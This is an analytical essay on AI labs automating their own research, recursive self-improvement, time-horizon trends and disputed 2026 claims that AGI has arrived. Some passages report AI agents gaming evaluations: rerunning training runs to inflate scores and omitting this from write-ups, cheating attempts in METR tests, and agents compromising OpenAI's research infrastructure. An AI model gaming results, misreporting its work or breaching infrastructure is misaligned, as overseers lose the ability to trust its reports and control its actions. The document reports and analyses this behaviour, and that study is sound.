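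OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with a more demanding measure, how often agents finish a task without help. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work:

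| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own", 2026). For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure.

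OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, and completion rates in the table vary enough between types of task that this could greatly affect the overall rate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would complete 52 per cent. If researchers then made three-quarters of them monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66 per cent with no improvement in the agents. Researchers could also have lowered the rate by handing over harder tasks, as people tend to do with a tool that has served them well. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

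Usage kept climbing, and in October it reached $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers clearly find the agents useful.

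OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its new models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern generating ideas, a part of research to which agents had barely contributed in September.

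### From automated research to general intelligence

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that people hold up recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the loop behind that idea. A company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. To get from there to AGI, someone has to accept four premises:

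1. AI can do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. When it does, AI improves much faster.
3. Each improved system speeds up the next round by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.
4. The improvements include the abilities that AGI requires and current systems lack.

If all four hold, AGI should follow fairly soon after research becomes automated, and a company on schedule to build an automated researcher is closer to AGI than its current products suggest. The intern is evidence mainly about whether AI can do the research, and only for well-defined tasks.

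### Tests of whole research projects

Two groups have tested whether AI can carry a project from a question to a result. Epoch AI gave its agents a problem that people had recently solved. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

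Judged generously, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen's full report (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, effectively a failure. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so a person would have to check everything an automated researcher like these produced.

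Epoch's comparison is harsh in that SDPO worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed to match it too. A group of people attempting the same task would have been a fairer standard. Still, newer models that already knew about SDPO did not fully solve the task either, which suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

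Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of AI usage, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human team without seeing the team's answer.

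The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were often good. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the usage budget unused. When automated reviews found serious faults, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents added caveats and carried on.

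Reviewers may be unfair to a paper if they know a machine wrote it and have already answered its question in their own way. Two papers is also a tiny sample. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improvement, which could have influenced their choices. But the scores don't look borderline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

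Both tests are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an intern. The agents could build and run experiments but could not reliably judge which were worth running or when an answer was good enough, and an intern's supervisor can make those judgments. The results are evidence against the claim that AI could already do the whole job in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about the March 2028 target, because the tested models are already several releases behind.

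### Time horizons

The best evidence that the remaining gap could close by then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

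March 2028 is sixteen months after that report, enough time for 4.4 more doublings. The horizon would grow about 22-fold, to almost 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. That is long enough for many research projects, so OpenAI's date looks reasonable if the trend continues and if METR's tasks represent research well.

Many people have gone further and read an AGI date directly from the trend. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that readers had taken METR's original study as confirmation of AGI within five years, when the study had little to do with AGI. Early in 2026, a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, said that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, suggesting a median of three years to AGI. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months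 is still tenfold growth a year.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts. Its horizon was about 11 hours if they counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR considered neither number a robust measurement, and judged that Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible.

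The tasks are a bigger limitation than the noise, because most are self-contained and easy to check, and much of research is neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a horizon of 27 hours doesn't apply to that kind of work.

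By OpenAI's own figures, its agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. The task length at which they succeeded about half the time on real work at OpenAI was therefore around three hours, perhaps a ninth of METR's figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

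Naam is right about the level, but real work also shows rapid growth. In October agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35 per cent) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23 per cent). Unless researchers had started giving them easier tasks, the length of job that agents could finish at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If it only doubled every seven months after that, a three-hour horizon in October would become about 16 hours by March 2028. An agent with that horizon would be a much better intern, but would still fall far short of 15 weeks.

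### What a faster part does for the whole

Suppose AI does master much of research. Progress still won't speed up by as much as the automated work does, because people and machines have to finish the rest at the old pace. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the time spent on research becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

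1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do seven days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those seven days shrink to 0.7 and the other three stay the same, so the project takes 3.7 days and goes 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take three days, so the speed-up could never exceed about 3.3.

AI as Normal Technology concludes that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would bring only a small overall gain if many bottlenecks remain. In this example the gain would be 3.3-fold, which few people would call small. A company that made three years of progress every year would be a serious matter for its competitors and for anyone trying to regulate it. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of an Anthropic risk report, which it said had missed the possibility that AI could accelerate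 research substantially before automating all of it.

The arithmetic also helps explain figures that seem to conflict. In November METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to the Indian Express. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Both figures could be right, because a twelvefold gain on work that took up 52 per cent of research time, with the rest unchanged, would make research as a whole 1.9 times as fast.

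More probably, the staff overestimated. METR had warned in its May review that such surveys are weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

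Benchmark scores are better evidence because they measure the models the process produces. METR's overall best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Rodriguez reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

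OpenAI's scores show a much smaller change. Its frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. That is 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, over a period in which OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to running several at once. The two companies used different baselines, and METR's study included unreleased Anthropic models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that heavy use of agents doesn't reliably double the pace of progress.

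### When the automated share grows

Amdahl's law treats the automated share as fixed, but defenders of the self-improvement argument reply that it will grow as better AI takes over work that people still do. That would raise the ceiling on the speed-up. In the ten-day project, automating an eighth day at the same tenfold speed would bring the speed-up to 3.6, more than any improvement on the original seven days could. The ceiling doubles each time the human share halves, from 3.3 with 30 per cent of the work left to 6.7 with 15 per cent and 13.3 with 7.5 per cent.

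This reply is sound, and the company data support it. Anthropic estimates that the share of work Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. OpenAI's agents improved on tasks of both lengths, and a few of its researchers now credit Codex with part of an idea.

But the remaining work is also the work that has resisted automation so far, and its share of the project grows. Once AI has cut seven days of work to 0.7, the three days of human work make up 81 per cent of the total. OpenAI wrote in September that its own least automatable tasks would take a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Planning is an obvious candidate, and so is waiting for experiments to run, because even a brilliant researcher with a fixed number of chips has to queue. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

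Whether the loop then sustains itself depends on how quickly research speeds up compared with how quickly it gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI makes research *g* times as fast as the last one, while the next generation takes *d* times as much work to build. Each generation then takes *d*/*g* times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and the ratio is one half, the following ones take six months, three months and so on, and any number of them fit into two years. If the ratio is 1, a new generation arrives every year. If it is above 1, progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research.

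The bottleneck weakens this argument most because it limits the total speedup. With a fixed human share of 30 per cent, research can never become more than 3.3 times faster than it was without AI, however many generations there are, so *g* must eventually fall towards 1. If the work keeps getting harder, the generations then start to take longer. Even a high level of automation therefore can't produce an explosion of progress unless the human share, and every other fixed delay, keeps shrinking towards zero.

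METR reported no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important evidence for the loop, but outsiders cannot examine it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed by the study. He wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. A single measured doubling of pace is consistent with his extrapolation, but equally consistent with a company that has automated about half of its research and will find the other half much harder.

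The companies may also choose to slow the loop down. In July 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused some training for two weeks. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects general progress to depend increasingly on developers' confidence in their monitoring. But such restraint has limits. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers' use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

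### Could an automated researcher fail to be general?

A system that planned, ran and wrote up every experiment at an AI company better than the staff did would meet the most ambitious version of OpenAI's 2028 target, even if it did badly at settling a boundary dispute between neighbours or drawing up a school timetable that the teachers would accept. Such a system would not be AGI under OpenAI's own charter, because AI research is a very small part of the world's economically valuable work. It would also fail Hassabis's definition, and Legg's if ordinary people can typically handle such disputes and timetables.

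Someone might object that no such system could exist, because good research takes general judgement. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found support this objection. Their agents misjudged how much time they had, ignored instructions about the length of the paper and stuck with plans that weren't working. These habits would be a problem in almost any office job, so an agent that overcame them would probably become more useful outside research as well.

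But one way of automating research may need less judgement. When methods can be compared by a score, agents can try thousands of variations and keep the best. AI as Normal Technology expects this to bring quick gains in areas such as the efficiency of AI systems, but doubts that it will lead to broad self-improvement. A company that automated its research mainly by searching for better scores could have a superb automated researcher that had learned little about boundary disputes.

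Current models can do well on benchmarks without being competent all round. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Epoch is a research organization, so its tasks should suit an AI researcher better than those of most jobs.

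A defender of the self-improvement argument can accept all this. An automated researcher doesn't have to be AGI if it can build AGI, and a system that handles boundary disputes badly might train a successor that handles them well. To do that, it would need examples of good settlements or a way to tell good ones from bad. In mathematics, it could write its own practice problems and check the answers by computer. But to find out whether a settlement lasts, it would have to wait to see whether the neighbours stopped arguing, even if it did AI research ten times faster.

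## Announcements that general intelligence is near or here

Altman was trying to get away from the term AGI when he set the target of an automated researcher, but by the end of the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders were using the term freely again. In less than two weeks, the news carried claims that OpenAI was about 80 per cent of the way to AGI, that it would have AGI by the end of the year, and that AGI had arrived.

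### A percentage, a forecast and a declaration

| When (2026) | Who | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Brockman | OpenAI is 70 to 80 per cent of the way to AGI | Percentage |
| 26 August | Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research | OpenAI is about 80 per cent of the way | Percentage |
| 26 August | Altman | OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI before the end of 2026 | Forecast |
| 3 September | Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Declaration |
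| By 7 September | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | Declaration |

Both August statements come from Heath's (2026) interviews for TIME, in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Brockman gave his estimate in the spring, when he also said the debate over how far text models could go was settled. "It is going to go to AGI," he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

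Nobody has published a scale for interpreting these percentages. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) ("What artificial general intelligence is"), a detailed Spanish-language account of the TIME interviews, describes Chen's 80 per cent as an internal estimate, not a scientific measurement.

Altman's forecast has a date, so it will turn out true or false, but it is a forecast of his own opinion. It will be false only if he considers none of OpenAI's systems to be AGI on 31 December 2026. It could come true even if nobody outside the company agreed with him or had used the system.

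Once general intelligence is defined, a declaration that it has arrived is either true or false now. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang made his claim in a social media post about the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Brockman hedged more than his slogan suggests. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. That predicts what most people will accept as AGI, so an opinion poll would test it better than a benchmark. He also told reporters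 that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. If so, the claim may not have become true on any particular day, and the word "era" avoids naming one.

If all these claims were placed on one scale, OpenAI would have covered the last fifth of the way to AGI in eight days. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said in July that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. On the same scale, AI would have surpassed humans a month before OpenAI was 80 per cent of the way to matching them.

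Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks.

### From an interview to a deadline

As other outlets repeated Altman's forecast, his expectation of what OpenAI would have became a company plan to release a product. Infobae reported that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system that he would consider AGI. The technology site Geeky Gadgets ran an article that survives in AInauten's summary, *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*. In that version, OpenAI planned to release a system that the company considered AGI, with Astra at the centre of the effort.

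Altman had not set a deadline. Infobae told its readers to treat his remarks as a forecast, not an announcement, and added that there is no universal method for certifying that AGI has arrived. But its headline attributed the 80 per cent figure to Altman, while the article correctly attributes it to Chen. Forlini's launch report also misstates OpenAI's old definition of AGI. It describes a system that can do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as people, but the charter describes one that outperforms people at most of that work.

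Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman told Axios (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on. If he is right, OpenAI could have a system it calls AGI for months while the public uses something weaker. Anyone waiting for the product in the headline would then think his forecast had failed, even though it had come true.

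AInauten's editors saw some value in a concrete date because companies can plan around it. They also pointed out that without a shared definition, OpenAI can decide for itself when it has achieved general intelligence.

### What 80 per cent could measure

The figure could be a share of tasks, but if Chen was using the charter's definition, he can't have meant that OpenAI's systems already outperformed people at 80 per cent of economically valuable work. The charter's threshold is most such work, so an autonomous system that did this would already be AGI.

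He might have meant the share of obstacles already overcome. Altman told Forbes that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", and a company that had made eight out of ten might call itself 80 per cent done. This reading assumes that OpenAI knows all the breakthroughs it needs. It also leaves the timing open, because the last two could take longer than the first eight.

The percentages don't give a reliable date for AGI. OpenAI began in late 2015, so about 10.7 years had passed by August 2026. If those years were 80 per cent of the time needed, another 2.7 would remain, and AGI would arrive in 2029. If Altman's forecast was right and only four months remained, about 97 per cent of the time had already passed. Moving from 75 per cent, the middle of Brockman's range, to Chen's 80 in roughly five months would leave another 20 months at the same speed. But Brockman and Chen may have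 had different things in mind, so the five-point difference may not represent any progress.

The most natural reading is still that the systems can do about four-fifths of what AGI would do. Even on that reading, the distance left depends on how tasks fit together. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks in a row, all of which have to come out right, and the tasks a system can't do are scattered at random. A system that can do a share *p* of tasks then finishes a share *p*¹⁰ of jobs:

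| Tasks the system can do | Ten-task jobs it finishes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

AI that can do 80 per cent of tasks can do only 11 per cent of jobs, and the other 89 per cent become possible as it learns the remaining tasks. A company at that stage could therefore still be near the start when progress is measured by jobs, and its products could improve very suddenly near the end.

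The 11 per cent figure depends on the tasks the system can't do being scattered randomly across jobs. The system would finish 80 per cent of jobs if those tasks all belonged to the same fifth of jobs, and none if every job contained two of them.

A second attempt can also change the result. Suppose the system succeeds four times out of five at every kind of task, notices when it has failed and can try once more. Its success rate per task rises to 96 per cent, and it finishes about 66 per cent of jobs. A system that always succeeds at four-fifths of the kinds of task and always fails at the rest gains nothing from trying again.

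A system that finishes only 11 per cent of jobs alone could still save an employer a great deal of labour, because it could do eight tasks in ten while a person did the other two. But it would not be "highly autonomous", which the charter also requires.

### One benchmark, two scores

The most widely repeated evidence for Astra was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all the games.

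ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports separate results for two harnesses (the software that surrounds a model during a test). The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

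| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, it does worse at low effort than at none. This may be because a model loses its hidden reasoning between moves unless it writes down the results.

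OpenAI had argued for the adapter's two settings in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it was puzzled that a model that had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics could do so poorly at these games. The complaint is reasonable, because a person playing one of these games doesn't have to forget every thought they didn't write down.

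ARC Prize set its own rules because it wanted to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If that is right, Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is evidence that it isn't AGI. If the Standard harness is an unfair handicap, the low score counts for much less, but the high one still doesn't establish AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

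The benchmark does show that Astra learns games impressively quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The comparison is fairly demanding because it excludes people who failed. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but Astra's results proved this wrong.

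Progress between models was also real, though many reports exaggerated it by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7, so that is the fair comparison. The Next Web admitted making this mistake in its launch coverage. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had recorded 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, so scores had risen from almost nothing within months. The adapter can't account for all of Astra's lead. If it tripled Sol's score, as OpenAI's July title suggests, Sol would still reach only about 23 per cent.

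But Astra was not the only model that could do this with help. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, reports that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. Strands is advertising its product, and its harness may give more help than OpenAI's. Still, if a near-perfect score in a favourable harness is a sign of AGI, the same reasoning applies to Opus 5, an older model from a rival company.

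Live Science calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web describes it as documented features that any developer can use. Both descriptions can be right, because anyone building on Astra can switch the features on, but OpenAI's hidden reasoning is of no use to a rival's model.

The published figure also changed before launch. An embargoed draft sent to reporters gave 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the live post gave 99.9 per cent, the result at high effort. OpenAI's post discloses that it reports the best score at any effort level. This makes little difference here, but it favours lucky runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent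 explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch while the model's configuration and the grading are still changing.

### Mathematics and invention

At a preview for important customers, Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios. Astra did well by this standard. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had not changed for more than 80 years.

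The model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, up from Sol's 83 per cent. Together with the prime number results, this is strong evidence of mathematical ability beyond that of almost anyone alive, but it is little evidence of generality. The charter doesn't require invention for AGI, since most paid work involves none, while Hassabis would want a new theory of physics as well as new theorems.

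### Work that people pay for

Judging a model against the charter's definition requires evidence about ordinary work, and the launch post includes some. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows across several applications. Sol had scored 18.1 per cent. This is a large improvement, but Astra still left more than half of the workflows unfinished.

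Brockman emphasized computer use most, in which the model operates software through the screen as a person does. He values it for its generality. Until now, developers have had to write a special connector for each program they wanted AI to use, and many programs offer no way to connect. A model that can use a screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle work with anything an office worker can. But the improvement in performance was modest. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6 per cent, against 65.7 for Sol and 70.2 for Opus 5. Astra had a bigger advantage over Sol in speed, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

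OpenAI left GDPval, a test of paid work, out of the post, as Tech Trenches complained. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, runs a version called GDPval-AA v2, and Live Science reports that Astra scored lower on it than its predecessor, Sol. The Next Web reports a drop of roughly 80 Elo points on an economically weighted benchmark, evidently the same one. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point deficit means that Astra's work would beat Sol's about 39 per cent of the time. The results were mixed, however, because Astra gained a similar amount on a test of long projects in knowledge work.

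GDPval-AA ranks models against each other, so a model can lose ground on it and still outperform people. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the charter's standard. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In Anthropic's launch results for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

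Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and freelance projects that people can do remotely are only a small part of the economy. But the index counts a tie as a success, while the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people. Astra's success rate on these projects by that standard is therefore at most 21 per cent, and "most" would require more than 50. On this evidence, neither Astra nor the stronger model that Anthropic released two months later meets OpenAI's definition of AGI.

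The speed of the rise is just as important. If we treat each project as ten tasks that must all succeed, completion rates of 2.5, 21 and 41 per cent correspond to success rates per task of about 69, 86 and 92 per cent. A success rate of just over 93 per cent per task would be enough to finish half of the projects. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but steady improvement in the parts would produce the kind of rapid rise in finished projects that the index has recorded. A model that passed the halfway mark would not need to be very different from Fable 5.2.

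### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published its comparison on 10 September, a week after the launch. There is no generally accepted test for AGI, so the society collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for Astra's result on each. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to tests of robots, self-driving cars and employment. They also include ten tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus cited in his reply to Huang.

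This is a useful check on a claim made without a definition, because a system that was AGI in any ordinary sense should do well on many of the tests. The society found evidence for Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but no direct evaluation of it on others. The missing results don't show that Astra lacks those abilities, but a claim that AGI has arrived needs evidence, and nobody had tested Astra on much of what people have meant by the term.

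The society also warned against pooling results from different systems. Its example was a proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September, five days after the launch. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. An internal model that was more capable than Astra and unavailable outside OpenAI found the proof. Astra was used only to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so crediting Astra with solving the problem confuses the two systems.

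Some of the society's own entries don't fully follow this warning. Its table lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors, for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something its designers can't account for. Borrowing evidence from a predecessor is less risky, because abilities usually carry over from one model to its successor, but it isn't entirely safe. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

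When the society wrote, it described the proof as still subject to independent scrutiny. The proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as a solution. Astra took 17 hours to formalize and check it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money. The remaining dispute is over how much the result settles. Scientific American explains that the proof relies on an added force acting on the fluid. The official problem statement allows this, so the problem as written is solved. But many experts had in mind a fluid without such a force, and it is unclear whether anyone can extend the method to that case.

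The proof is much better evidence for Altman's forecast than for Brockman's declaration. Altman was talking about what OpenAI would have by the end of the year, released or not, and he had singled out invention as the ability closest to AGI. Two weeks after TIME published the interview, OpenAI showed that it had an unreleased system that could settle a famous open question. This makes it easier to believe that Altman will call something AGI by December, though it doesn't show that the system can run an office.

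### Who thinks AGI is here

Brockman bases his case on how a system behaves, regardless of its design. His interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training, which is also one of Hassabis's conditions. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a model stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to what they need. He thought notes had gone "unreasonably far". The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him. Without any change to its weights, Astra earned well over half of the benchmark's possible score using only its own notes, and nearly all of it when it also kept its reasoning. But the games last hours at most, far less than the years over which an employee is expected to learn.

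Huang gave less of an argument, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in demand for AI. Long before Astra, others had concluded that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas, for example, thinks it arrived with the first large language models, so he would have no reason to date it to September 2026.

That date is the weakest part of the case for Astra. In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' general index, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65. If general ability makes a system AGI, Fable 5.1 had at least as good a claim on launch day. Brockman's willingness to include the previous or next model fits these figures better than Huang's statement that AGI arrived with Astra.

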